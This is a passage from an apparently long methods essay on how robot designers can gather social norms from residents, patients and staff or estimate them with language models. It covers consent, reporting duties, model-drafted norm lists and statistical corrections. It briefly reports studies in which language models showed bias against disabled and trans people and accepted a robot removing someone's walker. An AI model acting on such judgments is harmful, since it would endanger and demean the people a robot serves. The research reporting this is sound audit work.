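A survey would not have provided consent. Ruth's neighbors can't consent on her behalf to a robot entering her room, and her own "no" on a questionnaire would not have kept it out. To get her consent, the staff would have to ask her about her own room and make the robot follow her answer. That is feasible because a robot can store a different rule for each door, but a beep in the dining room can't be turned off for one resident and left on for the others. Some residents with dementia can't give informed consent, so somebody else has to decide for them.

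If the designer had asked Ruth, she might also have raised a problem the designer had not thought of. Suppose she finds her glass by touch and objects mainly because the robot keeps putting it down somewhere else. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) notes that some blind people arrange their household objects very carefully, so moving them can be disruptive. The designer could solve Ruth's problem by having the robot return the glass to the same spot, and none of the other 31 would object. But the model predicted only how many residents would answer "no", not why, and a survey with only a yes-or-no box would also have missed Ruth's reason.

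A survey also gives residents stronger grounds for a later complaint. Suppose that in March Ruth reaches for the glass, knocks over the jug and slips on the wet floor. If she had answered a survey, the home would have her dated objection on file, and she could use it to hold the manager accountable. The model's output indicates that about nine residents would object, but doesn't identify her as one of them. It still helps her, because the manager can't claim not to have known that residents might mind. But her position is weaker than if she had told someone, even though the prediction was correct.

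Last, Ruth may want to know who decided this. After a survey, the manager could say, "We asked everyone, most of you agreed, and I went with the majority." After a prediction, an honest manager would say, "A model estimated that most of you would agree, and I went with that." The manager made the decision in both cases, so Ruth can learn who decided even if nobody surveyed the residents. But the manager has to take responsibility for the decision and not present the estimate as the residents' own choice.

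Ruth has therefore lost the chance to record an objection and, if the survey left room for reasons, to explain it. Her answers would not have given her a veto over what happens in her own bedroom, but they might have prevented a fall.

### Concerns the rating scales missed

There is some experimental evidence that people raise things a designer did not ask about. In *We Don't Ask Such Things*, Mott, Smith and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on how a robot should respond to unethical requests. The original collected only ratings, from 31 students at an engineering university. The new version added an open question and had 200 participants from Prolific.

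Each participant watched four videos of about ten seconds each. In every video, a worker waits until a teammate has left the room and then asks the robot for something inappropriate, such as help with cheating or tampering with pay codes. The robot objects in one of four styles. Participants rated how wrong the request was, whether the reply's harshness fit the request, and how polite, appropriate, effective and natural the reply was.

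People rated direct replies as more appropriate than indirect ones. On a scale from 1 to 7, a formal, polite reply averaged 6.14 and a blunt one 5.76, while two indirect styles averaged 5.24 and 5.14. A designer who saw only these figures would conclude that the robot should object directly and politely, and would start working on the wording.

In an open-ended question, Mott and colleagues asked what else people would want to know if they were judging the robot in a real workplace. Seventeen participants raised the robot's power to enforce its designers' norms, and 16 asked whether the organization had given it authority over the workers. About 15 mentioned its creators' values and biases, and about 20 wanted to know what data it collected or who would see them. None of the scales covered these concerns. Mott and colleagues conclude that roboticists should consider whether a robot should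 rebuke people at all, which matters more than how it phrases the rebuke.

About a tenth of the participants or fewer raised each of these concerns. The question did not mention power or surveillance, so the counts show that people have these concerns but not how many would agree if asked directly. A model given the same question might well have listed surveillance and authority too, because people have written a great deal about both, but Mott and colleagues did not test one. Their result is therefore better evidence for adding an open question than for asking people instead of a model. People have a clearer advantage with concerns that depend on a particular place, like the position of Ruth's glass.

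### When a robot knows who it is serving

A designer might tell the model that Ruth is blind to help it predict what she in particular would want. Azeem and colleagues tested what models did with such personal information. They added descriptions of people to prompts for robot tasks and measured the probability that GPT-3.5 and a small open model, Mistral 7B, gave to each possible action.

GPT-3.5 assigned low trust to blind and paralyzed people as partners in manufacturing work. For a robot meeting a blind person, it chose a facial expression of pity, which many disabled people consider demeaning. It almost always picked the nondisabled person to carry a box or cook dinner. More specific descriptions sometimes made matters worse. For example, it associated "trans woman" with a dirty room, but not "woman" alone.

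The researchers also asked four chatbots from December 2023 whether harmful tasks were acceptable for a robot. The only task that all four accepted was taking away a person's mobility aid without permission, which the prompt described as moving it into a corner. A robot that moved a walker into the corner of a bedroom would strand the person who needs it. People who depend on walkers would see the problem immediately, but a survey of the general public might include very few of them.

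These models are old, so current ones may not make the same mistakes. The chatbots also judged each task only once under those instructions, and no physical robot took part. Azeem and colleagues note that disabled people sometimes need more time and support from a robot than others do, and sometimes less, so treating everyone identically would not solve the problem either. Someone has to find out which differences in treatment people want.

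An audit by researchers doesn't fully ensure accountability to the people who live with the robot. Azeem and colleagues acknowledge that their own perceptions limited which actions they counted as harmful, and that they did not collect feedback from all the affected communities. An audit can still catch a dangerous system before it enters anyone's home. In the published version of their paper, they call for independent safety certification similar to the standards in aviation and medicine, according to a Carnegie Mellon University article by Lindahl (2025).

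### Whether a survey does any better

Accountability is a reason to ask residents and staff, but it isn't a reason to prefer an online panel to a model. The 200 people who watched the videos were never going to work with that robot. If Ruth's home had bought ratings from Prolific, strangers would have decided whether a machine could enter her room, and she would have had no more say than she did under the model's prediction. A designer choosing between a model and a panel of strangers should compare their accuracy and cost.

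Defenders of models can also point out that the designer chooses a survey's questions and can ignore the answers. Agnew and colleagues would agree that being involved in a process is different from having power over it. They want participants to help set the agenda and to have some means of recourse, and most norm surveys offer neither. A questionnaire therefore doesn't give residents a full say, but it can put Ruth's objection on record. The home could give that objection more weight by committing in advance to act on certain answers, for example by promising that the robot will stay out of any room whose occupant says no.

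People may endorse unjust norms. Most residents might want the robot to avoid a neighbor with dementia who shouts, so that she gets her water last or not at all. People also sometimes go along with a norm they privately dislike because they believe everyone else supports it. These are good reasons not to treat the majority as the final authority, but they don't justify preferring a model, because a model that accurately predicts the residents' answers will predict the unjust ones too. Whichever method the home uses, it needs some limits that no majority can override, such as a rule that everyone gets water.

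### Rules that residents can see and challenge

The best reply in defense of models is that people can inspect and contest their output. The home could post the robot's full list of norms by the entrance, with the model's name, the prompt and the date. Residents, night cleaners and visiting relatives could read the list and object to any line. That might give more people more influence than a questionnaire that 40 residents fill in once.

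*Designing for Disagreement* (Ng, 2026) proposes a procedure for robots that serve several people at once and have to make some of them wait. The organization first approves a short menu of priority rules, such as helping the most urgent case first or following the order of the queue, and excludes discriminatory ones. Authorized staff choose one rule for a shift. When the robot makes someone wait, it states the rule it is following. That person can object to the decision and ask for a staff member, without changing the rule for everyone else. The robot logs the objection and its outcome for later review.

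In Ng's example, a robot in a busy station meets a tourist who wants directions and a distressed person who has lost a wallet. It helps the distressed person first and tells the tourist why. In the care home, a similar procedure could let Ruth ask the robot why it came in and have a nurse follow up.

Ng has not tested the procedure with users, and warns that some people may find it harder than others to object, or may not bother if they expect nothing to happen. Both problems seem likely in a care home. A resident would have to learn that the rule exists, find out whom to tell, and be willing to criticize the people who help her wash and dress. A list by the entrance is no use to Ruth unless someone reads it to her. The organization also writes the menu, so residents have no say in which rules are available unless the home invites them to help.

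Even a good complaints procedure usually starts after the robot has done something. That is acceptable when a mistake is minor and easy to reverse, as with where the robot waits or which announcements it makes. For rules on such matters, publishing the rules a model proposes and answering objections could reasonably replace an initial survey of residents. But the designer should ask the people affected before the robot arrives if a rule covers entering bedrooms, moving walkers or recording conversations.

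### Telling people what the robot runs on

People can't challenge a model's influence on a robot if they don't know about it. *Reporting Guidelines for Large Language Models in Human–Robot Interaction* (Matuszek, Williams and colleagues, 2026) sets out what researchers who build language models into robots should report, and to whom. It identifies five groups to report to, drawing on a workshop with more than 30 attendees. The table adds an example of each group from the care home.

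| Group | Example in the care home | What the group needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | A university team studying the robot | Architecture, models, data, prompts and ethical risks |
| Engineers | Developers at the robot company | What the model depends on, its inputs and outputs, known failures and ethical risks |
| End users | Nurses who work with the robot | How the model influences the robot's behavior, and known ethical risks |
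| Decision makers | The manager who buys the robot | How the model influences the robot's behavior, and known ethical risks |
| Lawyers and regulators | A care inspector | Ethical risks and legal considerations |

Matuszek and colleagues recognize that some end users, such as nurses who work with medication delivery robots, can't choose whether to use a robot. They leave bystanders out of their discussion, though they accept that bystanders may have relevant concerns, such as privacy. It isn't obvious whether Ruth is an end user or a bystander, because she drinks the water the robot brings but may never give it an instruction. Her visitors and the cleaners are more clearly bystanders, and the robot may record them too.

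Behavioral scientists have a similar tool. *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) is meant to make research with these models more transparent, reproducible and ethically accountable. A robot designer could adopt the same basic practice with almost no effort by recording which model supplied each norm, the prompt used and the date. If Ruth then complained, the home could at least trace the rule to its source.

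Telling residents about a rule is different from asking them about it. A company may have a formal duty to consult residents or staff, depending on where it sells the robot and what the robot does. Before deciding whom to ask, it should check IEEE 7000, an engineering standard on ethical concerns in system design, and the EU's current rules if it sells there.

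## Models draft the norms and people rate them

Staff and patients on a hospital ward have little time for surveys. A designer can have a language model draft the norms, so that people mainly judge the list and add what is missing. The table shows one way to organize this for a delivery robot.

| Step | What it takes in | What it produces | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | A dozen people from the ward | Norms in their own words | People forget norms or think them too obvious to write down |
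| Draft | A description of the ward, the robot and its tasks | A long list of candidate norms | The model leaves out local norms and adds plausible ones that nobody holds |
| Merge | Both lists | One list without duplicates | Two norms with different conditions become one |
| Rate | The merged list and a larger group from the ward | The strength of each norm and the spread of answers | Raters approve whatever sounds reasonable |
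| Add | The rated list | Norms that nobody had listed | People read the list and can't think of anything else |
| Settle | Norms that clash or divide people | A rule for each case | The majority wins by default |
| Record | All the decisions | The source, ratings, approver and date for each norm | Nobody updates the record when a rule changes |

Many narrow prompts will probably produce a better draft than one broad prompt. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, found that models' ideas for student products were more alike than people's. Pooling ideas from different companies' models and giving the models varied personas or constraints brought the diversity close to the human level. Generating 1,000 ideas instead of 100 also widened the range, though the models still had difficulty reaching some areas that people had explored. For a ward,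 this suggests asking separately about each room, role and time of day. Using several models should help more with drafting than with average ratings, because raters still see a norm that only one model drafts.

Merging norms that look like duplicates takes some care. If "be quiet at night" is merged into "be quiet", for example, a robot may fail to announce itself during the day.

Ratings alone don't settle every conflict. People may give high ratings to both "announce yourself before entering" and "don't wake a sleeping patient", so the designer has to ask them about the case where the two clash. If people disagree about a single norm, such as greeting patients by name, the robot may be able to store each patient's preference. Otherwise someone with authority over the ward has to decide, and the record should name that person. The record should also list the norms each rater saw, so that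 nobody is counted as approving a norm they never read.

### False norms and missing norms

Raters can identify inappropriate norms in the model's draft, but they can't rate norms the model left out. If the model drafts "greet every visitor" and people on the ward rate it as inappropriate, the designer removes it. The raters won't be asked about leaving the linen room door open unless the model drafts a norm about it. High ratings therefore show that the listed norms are good, but the list may still be incomplete.

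A false norm in the draft wastes a few minutes of the raters' time, but if the draft omits a real norm, the robot can be left free to break it every day. A designer should therefore prefer a long draft with some false norms to a short one that is all correct.

An early project shows how much people may need to add to a model's draft. *NORMBANK* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) used OpenAI's GPT-3 to draft roles and behaviors for 129 settings. The prompts also asked for unexpected behaviors, to get beyond the most typical ones. Workers in the United States then described the conditions under which each behavior would be expected, okay or unexpected. In a hospital waiting room, for example, a young child may dance, but people wouldn't expect it of an adult visiting a dying relative. The resulting collection contains 155,000 norms.

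The workers could choose a condition from a menu or type their own. They typed their own only 9% of the time when the condition was a person's role, but 59% of the time when it was what the person was doing. A model drafting norms for a hospital ward may similarly cover nurses and visitors but miss the case of a nurse who is counting out controlled drugs. GPT-3 had drafted the behaviors, and the workers could add conditions to them but could not propose new behaviors.

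Other people later judged only 55% of the workers' descriptions correct. When a later version of GPT-3 wrote the conditions itself, the figure rose to 61%, but Ziems and colleagues found that its answers tended to be more conventional. So a model's draft can score higher than people's own work while covering fewer unusual cases.

### How a draft affects what people add

People add little to a list they have been given, so inviting them to add missing norms may not turn up many. In a poll about the 2008 US presidential election, the Pew Research Center asked some voters an open question about which issue mattered most to them. It gave others five options and let them name something else. Of the voters asked the open question, 43% named an issue that was not among the five, compared with 8% of those who heard the options. These voters were choosing one answer, so people might add more when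 a survey explicitly asks what is missing.

Memory research suggests one reason. *The Many Faces of Part-List Cuing* (Lehmer and Bäuml, 2018) reviews experiments in which people study a list and later try to recall it. Seeing some of the items usually makes people recall fewer of the others, perhaps because the visible items keep coming to mind. But it can help them recall more when the original context is no longer fresh in their minds, for instance after 48 hours. A few examples might therefore help a nurse answering at home after a week off, but hinder one answering on the ward. People working together also recall fewer items in total than the same number working separately, which is a reason to collect lists individually and not at a staff meeting.

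The closest test of a model-drafted list is a small study, *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), in which four policy experts identified the topics in interviews about AI policy in India. Two worked without the model and found 14 and 21 topics, or 27 after they removed the overlap. The other two saw a list of 22 topics from GPT-4. They found 14 and 12, and agreed on a final list of only 12. They edited the model's list mostly by grouping or deleting topics.

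The gap between 27 and 12 overstates the effect, because the pair with the draft had 20 different topics before they trimmed their list. The experts also read different interviews. But all four later agreed on a list of 20 topics, and five of these did not appear in the model's list in any form. One of the five was advocacy by civil society, which the experts had found in 16% of the material and might have missed if they had all started from the draft.

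When people start using the model also seems to matter. In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to think of points supporting a claim about health. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and half had to write at least three points of their own first. Those who started alone produced more points, which were less similar to the model's. They also spent about two minutes longer on the task, which may partly explain the extra points.

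It therefore makes sense for some people to list norms before anyone on the ward sees the draft. A designer can then prompt them for more without supplying answers, by asking "What changes at night?" or "What would annoy the cleaners?" Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, recommend that AI offer only hints while people are first thinking of ideas. In their workshops with 54 participants, AI assistance improved teams' lists of the possible effects of a chatbot companion, but did little to improve the lists for a system that allocates kidneys. Ward norms may be more like the kidney case, since they depend on specialist knowledge.

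#### Approving whatever the model suggests

Seeing a model's draft can also affect how people rate it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 online workers labeled quotes from community conversations by theme. When the workers saw no suggestions, their majority decisions included 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen. When they saw GPT-4's labels, the share rose to 81–87%, and telling them that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent the increase. One label, for people who based their vaccine decisions on data, went from 4 quotes to 19.

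The workers may have overlooked some labels until they saw the suggestions. But if people on a ward agree with a model after seeing its answers, their agreement is weak evidence that the model was right. The survey should therefore show raters each norm without the model's estimate of its strength. The designer can tell them that a model drafted part of the list, but not which part.

Including some norms that clearly belong elsewhere is also useful. In the experiments by Malle and colleagues, people accepted about half of the prescriptions from other scenes. If people on the ward approve "keep your voice down so others can read", a norm from a library, the designer will know that their approval of the other norms doesn't reliably show that those norms suit the ward.

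### Estimating how many norms are missing

Researchers can use two independent lists to estimate how many norms are on neither. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, from two catches. In an invented example, a model lists 60 norms for a ward, people list 50, and 30 are on both.

The model found 30 of the people's 50 norms, or 60%. If it found the same share of all the ward's norms, its 60 norms are 60% of the total, so the total is

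$$\frac{60 \times 50}{30} = 100$$

Together the lists contain 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different norms, so about 20 are missing.

The designer should do this calculation after people have removed the false norms. Suppose they reject 10 of the norms that only the model listed. The model's list then has 50 norms, the estimated total falls to 50 × 50 / 30 ≈ 83, and the two lists together contain 70 different norms. The estimated number of missing norms therefore falls from 20 to about 13.

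The method also fails if people see the model's draft before writing their own list. Suppose the draft leads them to write down 10 of the model's norms in place of 10 of their own. The overlap rises to 40, the estimated total falls to 75, and the two lists together contain 70 different norms. Only five norms seem to be missing, although people have contributed fewer of their own.

Even when people work independently, both lists probably favor the same obvious norms. The next table, also invented, uses the same numbers as the first example (60, 50 and 30), but the ward really has 200 norms.

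| Kind of norm | True number | On the model's list | On the people's list | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 40 | 36 | 30 | 27 |
| Less obvious | 160 | 24 | 20 | 3 |
| All | 200 | 60 | 50 | 30 |

The lists still contain 80 different norms, so 120 are missing instead of 20. The large overlap on obvious norms makes both lists look more complete than they are. The formula gives the right totals when applied to each row separately, 40 (36 × 30 / 27) and 160 (24 × 20 / 3). A designer can't sort norms this neatly in practice, but could make separate estimates for, say, general manners and rules about particular rooms. With an overlap of only three, one more shared norm would change the estimate from 160 to 120, so that estimate is very rough. The designer should treat the simple estimate of 20 as a minimum. If even that is high, the designer should ask more people to list norms, starting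 with groups that haven't contributed yet, such as night cleaners.

### Testing the questions before people see them

Raters can't judge a norm properly if they misread it. "The robot should wait for a nurse" could mean that it should let a nurse go first through a door, or that it should stay outside until one arrives. An average rating wouldn't show which meaning each rater had in mind.

*UNEXPECTEDPARROTS* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that looks for such problems before a survey goes out. The system has 50 simulated respondents answer the draft questionnaire and saves the reasoning they generate before each answer. Another model uses this reasoning to identify faulty questions and suggest missing ones, and the researcher chooses which suggestions to act on. The simulated answers don't have to match real ones, because an ambiguous question needs rewording whether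 a person or a model notices it.

The researchers tested the system on a 112-item survey about AI-generated misinformation. The system produced 82 criticisms of the questions, compared with 34 from a baseline model that read the survey without simulating anyone. Four of the researchers rated the quality of the criticisms from 0 to 3. The system's criticisms averaged 2.44, the baseline's averaged 2.31, and comments from a $200 pilot with six people averaged 1.53. The system found 49 moderate or serious faults that the baseline missed, and missed 11 that the baseline found. Part of this advantage may come from the system's newer model, since it identified faults with Claude Opus 4.8 and the baseline used Opus 4.6.

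Twelve researchers then tried the system on their own studies. One was surveying women in Ethiopia about access to phones, and the system flagged her questions for assuming a husband, although many of the women were widowed or had never married. Researchers who worked in India and Ethiopia found some of the simulated people outdated or unrealistic but still considered the criticisms useful. The system didn't reliably save time: of the 11 who answered a question about this, five said they had spent longer than they would have on their own, and four said less. In a norm survey, it would mainly help make better use of the raters' time. It can't replace the people who list norms, because a simulated night nurse has no experience of working on the ward.

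### Asking people why

When people reject a norm, their reasons can help the designer improve it. Patients might give "greet patients by name" a low rating because visitors in the corridor would overhear. The designer could then limit the greeting to private rooms instead of dropping the norm.

GRACE, the household robot system by Doğan and colleagues, uses people's explanations to revise a language model's judgments. People rated how appropriate nine robot actions were in pictures of home scenes, from 1 to 5, and explained their ratings. The researchers sorted the explanations into categories such as safety, crowding and how close the robot was, then trained a small neural network to predict the human ratings from the language model's ratings and these categories.

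GRACE reduced the root mean square error of GPT-4o's ratings from 1.37 points to 1.10, and raised their correlation with people's ratings from 0.34 to 0.52. Root mean square error gives large misses more weight than mean absolute error does. The explanations account for only part of the improvement. On the scenes with usable explanations, a similar network that learned from human ratings alone had an error of 1.21, compared with 1.09 for GRACE. The rest of the improvement came from using human ratings to correct GPT-4o's ratings, which doesn't require explanations.

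GRACE was much less successful at predicting which scenes people would disagree on. On the larger of two datasets, the best method had a balanced accuracy of 56%, compared with 50% for guessing. On the smaller one, which had about 15 raters per scene instead of three, the best result was 64%. People who tried the same task did no better than chance. These predictions are therefore too unreliable for a designer to use in deciding which drafted norms people need to see.

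### How many hours it saves

This invented example compares the human hours needed for a full survey of one ward with those needed for a drafted list. In the full survey, 60 people each spend 20 minutes listing norms and write 30 answers. With a draft, only 12 people do this, and the model adds 60 norms. Two coders each spend 15 seconds on every answer to merge duplicates. For simplicity, both methods end with 80 norms, which 40 people rate at 30 seconds per norm.

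| Task | Full survey | Drafted list |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing and checking the draft | 0 hours | 2 hours |
| Listing norms | 20 hours | 4 hours |
| Merging duplicates | 15 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Rating norms | 26.7 hours | 26.7 hours |
| Settling conflicts | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| Total | 67.7 hours | 42.2 hours |

The draft saves 25.5 hours, or 38%. A longer draft would save less, because 40 people spend 30 seconds each rating every extra norm, or 20 minutes in all. If the model added 77 more false norms, the saving would disappear. The designer can reduce this time by first showing each norm to five people, which takes two and a half minutes, and dropping it if all five firmly reject it.

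People don't always work faster with a model's help. In the study by Choi and colleagues, the experts assigned topics to new interviews at 225 words a minute with the model's suggestions and 96 without them. But the workers in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues took longer with GPT-4's suggestions (66 to 79 seconds per quote, compared with 54 without), partly because they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were.

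Rating takes up 63% of the hours that remain in the example, and a better draft would barely reduce that time. To save much more of people's time, the designer would have to collect fewer ratings per norm.

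## Correcting model estimates with a small human sample

A designer who wants to collect fewer human ratings per norm can recover some of the lost accuracy with a model's estimates. However, a model that matches people on some norms may not be reliable on the rest. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) explains why a good result in one setting may not carry over to another.

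One reason is that the model may have seen the test questions during training but not the new ones. Hullman and colleagues cite a review in which only one of 53 studies had compared models' predictions for new scenarios with people's. Another reason is that a model's errors may differ across whatever the designer is comparing. If a model is 0.3 points too high for nurses and 0.3 too low for visitors, its errors average zero, but it gets the difference between the groups wrong by 0.6. In a simulation that Hullman and colleagues describe, labels that were 90% correct biased a result by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

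A designer with a fixed list of behaviors can avoid the first problem by choosing the test items at random. If people rate a random 60 of the 1,200 hospital items, the model's average error on those 60 is a fair estimate of its average error on the whole list, even if the model has memorized some of the items. The estimate holds only for that list and that group of people, so the designer would need to run a new test for a new hospital.

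Hullman and colleagues don't object to using models for exploration, such as narrowing 50 possible greetings to the five worth testing on people. Even then, models tend to exaggerate effects. In one comparison of 156 experiments, model responses showed statistically significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where human responses had shown none. A designer might therefore spend time testing differences that don't matter to people, but the test would reveal the mistake. Hullman and colleagues recommend using human data to correct any model estimates that will go into a robot without further testing.

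### Prediction-powered inference

The main method for correcting model estimates with a small human sample is prediction-powered inference. Suppose a hospital wants to know how its 5,000 recent patients would rate, on a scale from 0 to 9, a robot that greets them by name. A model predicts each patient's rating from facts such as age and length of stay, and the predictions average 6.2. Staff then ask 50 of the patients, picked at random, and their ratings average 5.1. The model's predictions for the same 50 average 6.5, which is 1.4 points too high. Subtracting this error from 6.2 gives a corrected estimate of 4.8 for all 5,000 patients.

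The corrected estimate is lower than the 50 patients' average because the model predicted higher ratings for them than for patients in general. The staff seem to have picked, by chance, people who like greetings a little more than most, so the method subtracts 0.3 points.

In symbols, Y is a person's rating, X is what the model knows about that person, and f(X) is the model's prediction. A bar marks an average, and n is the number of people in the survey. The estimate is

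$$\hat{\mu} = \bar{f}_{\text{records}} + \left(\bar{Y} - \bar{f}_{\text{survey}}\right)$$

The first term is the model's average prediction over everyone in the records, and the second is the average of the human answer minus the model's prediction in the survey. A bias in the model cancels because it enters the two terms with opposite signs. If every prediction were a point higher, the first term would rise to 7.2, the second would fall to −2.4, and the estimate would still be 4.8. This works for any bias, including one that affects only older patients, as long as the 50 respondents are a random sample of the same population and the model was not trained on their answers.

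The gain in precision comes from the second term. A normal survey average has variance Var(Y)/n. When the records cover many more people than the survey, the first term adds almost no variance, so the corrected estimate has variance Var(Y − f(X))/n. The survey then only has to average out the part of people's ratings that the model can't predict. If well-scaled predictions account for a share R² of the variance in people's ratings, the unpredicted share is 1 − R², and the effective sample size is

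$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{n}{1-R^2}$$

With an R² of 0.2, the 50 patients give the precision of 62.5. With 0.4 they give that of about 83.

Poor predictions can make the estimate worse, because subtracting a number unrelated to people's ratings only adds noise. Newer versions of the method therefore give the correction a weight λ between 0 and 1:

$$\hat{\mu}_\lambda = \bar{Y} - \lambda\left(\bar{f}_{\text{survey}} - \bar{f}_{\text{records}}\right)$$

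In the hospital example, a weight of 1 gives 4.8, a weight of 0.5 gives 4.95, and a weight of 0 gives the patients' own average of 5.1. The best weight depends on how closely the predictions rise and fall with people's ratings, and the designer estimates it from the survey. In a large survey, using this weight makes the result at least as precise as the human average. In a small one, the estimates of the gap and the weight are unreliable. Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher with enough human data to correct a model well might be just as happy using the human data alone.

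### Small gains in practice

Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, tested the method on 83 questions from two large American surveys, 46 about health and 37 about opinions. For the records, they used census data on more than three million people, including their age, education, income and occupation. They compared language models with conventional statistical predictors trained on people's answers to the same questions. The table shows the average gain in effective sample size when estimating an average answer.

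| Source of predictions | Health questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor trained on earlier years of the survey | 12.2% | 7.5% |
| Predictor trained on the same year's survey | 9.8% | 6.5% |
| Best language model | 2.6% | 2.8% |

With a gain of 2.8%, 50 patients would give about as much information as 51. The largest gains, 34% to 36%, were for questions such as how healthy people consider themselves, probably because health depends a good deal on age and income. Ratings of a robot's manners seem closer to opinions than to health, so their gains are likely to be toward the lower end.

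Earlier results were also modest. Hullman and colleagues report that adding 100,000 model predictions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas raised the effective sample size to 11,275 at most. In a study of two social surveys with 100 human answers each, the gain was no more than 14%.

Language models are most useful here when nobody has asked the question before, because a conventional predictor has nothing to learn from. For people's ratings of their own health, Wei and Zhu found that GPT-5-mini predicted about as well as a predictor trained on 1,000 people's answers. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* reports that the equivalent training sample ranged from about 20 people for predicting hourly wages to about 600 for predicting who owns a home. A designer asking how patients feel about a new robot has no earlier answers to train a predictor on. But the method needs facts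 about thousands of patients, and a hospital may have good reasons not to put those into a language model.

### Two kinds of R-squared

These gains are small even though models reached an R-squared of about 0.9 on everyday norms. That figure measures how well a model predicts the differences between scenarios, while the formula depends on how well it predicts the differences between people answering one question. If the 0.9 figure did belong in the formula, ten people would give the precision of 100.

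In the invented example below, four patients rate three behaviors from 0 to 9, and the model estimates every average perfectly.

| Behavior | Model | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announces itself, then enters | 7 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Waits outside for a nurse | 5 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Enters silently | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

R-squared is 1 across the three behaviors. It is 0 across the four patients rating any one behavior, because the model predicts the same rating for all of them and so misses that Ana rates waiting lower than Ben does. Such a model adds nothing to the estimate, because if it predicts the same number c for everybody, the estimate is c plus the average of Y − c, which is the average of Y.

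Prediction-powered inference helps a designer only if the predictions vary from person to person in line with people's real answers. The simulated answers that Dillion and colleagues generated from people's age, religion and other details accounted for about 8% of the variance in those people's real answers. With predictions that accurate, surveying ten people gives about the same precision as surveying eleven without predictions.

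Giving a model more detail about each person doesn't always make its answers more useful. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, used answers that GPT-4o had given in the role of particular Americans, based on long profiles of them. The best weight on the model's answers was zero for 26 of 68 questions, and giving the answers full weight made the estimates less precise for 37 of the 68. GPT-4o's answers to one set of questions were close to people's on average, the fourth most accurate of 14 sets, but barely improved precision. In a political survey with less detailed profiles and a Gemini model, the best weight was zero for 40 of 133 questions.

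### Ten people and a model

A robot designer usually has hundreds of norms, with one model estimate and money for a few human ratings for each. To make use of the model's accuracy across scenarios, the designer has to take a weighted average of the model's estimate and the human average for each norm.

The more precise source should get more weight. An average of n raters has variance s²/n, where s is the standard deviation of individual ratings. Let m be the standard deviation of the model's errors across norms. The best weights are proportional to one over each variance, so they are n/s² for the people and 1/m² for the model. Multiplying both by s² leaves n for the people and s²/m² for the model. That second number, k, is the number of raters the model is worth, and the combined estimate is

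$$\frac{n \times \text{human average} + k \times \text{model's estimate}}{n + k}$$

The designer treats the model as k extra raters who all gave the same answer. If the model's errors are independent of the raters', the combined estimate has variance s²/(n + k). GPT-4.5 was worth about seven raters on American norms, so ten people plus the model give the precision of about seventeen people. If the ten raters average 4.3 and the model's estimate is 6, the combined estimate is (43 + 42)/17 = 5.

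The benefit shrinks as the number of raters grows. The table assumes that individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2.02 points, as in the American data.

| Human raters per norm | Typical error, people alone | Typical error with the model | Equivalent number of raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.17 | 0.64 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 17 |
| 40 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 47 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 107 |

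A designer who can recruit only three night nurses gains a lot if the model's estimates are as useful as answers from seven. But the figure of seven comes from the general public judging human conduct, so the designer has to find the figure for nurses judging robots.

A designer can roughly estimate a model's bias and accuracy from a small random sample of norms. Suppose ten people rate each of 60 norms, and the designer subtracts the human average from the model's estimate for each. If the average gap is −0.5, the model is too strict, and the designer adds 0.5 to all its estimates. Suppose the squares of the remaining gaps then average 1.0, and individual ratings have a variance of 4. The raters' sampling error accounts for 4/10 = 0.4 of the 1.0, and the model's error accounts for the other 0.6. The corrected estimates are therefore about as accurate as the average of 4/0.6 ≈ 7 raters. If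 the squared gaps averaged 2.4 instead, the model's error would account for 2.0, and the estimates would be only as accurate as the average of two raters.

#### When the model is badly wrong

Weighting reduces the typical error over many norms, but unlike prediction-powered inference it doesn't remove the model's bias on each one. GPT-4.5 estimated 3.02 for waving to a friend in one's own room, which people rated 7.72. If ten raters had averaged exactly 7.72, combining their average with the model's estimate would have given 5.8, almost two points too low, so the designer would have done better using the raters alone.

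However, the human ratings can also help detect bad model estimates. With ten raters and a model estimate worth seven raters, the two estimates should typically differ by about 1 point, and by more than 2 points on only about one norm in twenty. A difference of 4.7 is a clear sign that something is wrong. The designer could ignore the model wherever the difference exceeds 2 points and ask more people about those norms. This would discard a few good estimates and require some extra ratings.

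The model's errors also have to be independent of the raters' errors. If the ten raters come from an online panel of mostly young people, and the model's answers resemble young people's, both may be wrong about older patients in the same direction. The combined estimate would then look more precise than it is. The same happens if some raters use a model to answer for them.

### People and models as one crowd

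A 2026 preprint, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, tested combinations of people and models on the 555 American scenarios. Its 320 participants did the same task as the six models, estimating the average rating instead of giving their own. This makes the comparison fairer than the one by Strimling and colleagues, but the models were still clearly better than the average participant. People often guessed that a behavior was completely right or completely wrong, even though few averages are that extreme.

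Averaging participants' guesses greatly improved accuracy because people erred in different directions, but averaging models' guesses helped little because models tend to make the same mistakes. Groups that included both people and models did substantially better than groups of either alone, as the weighting formula predicts when the two make different errors.

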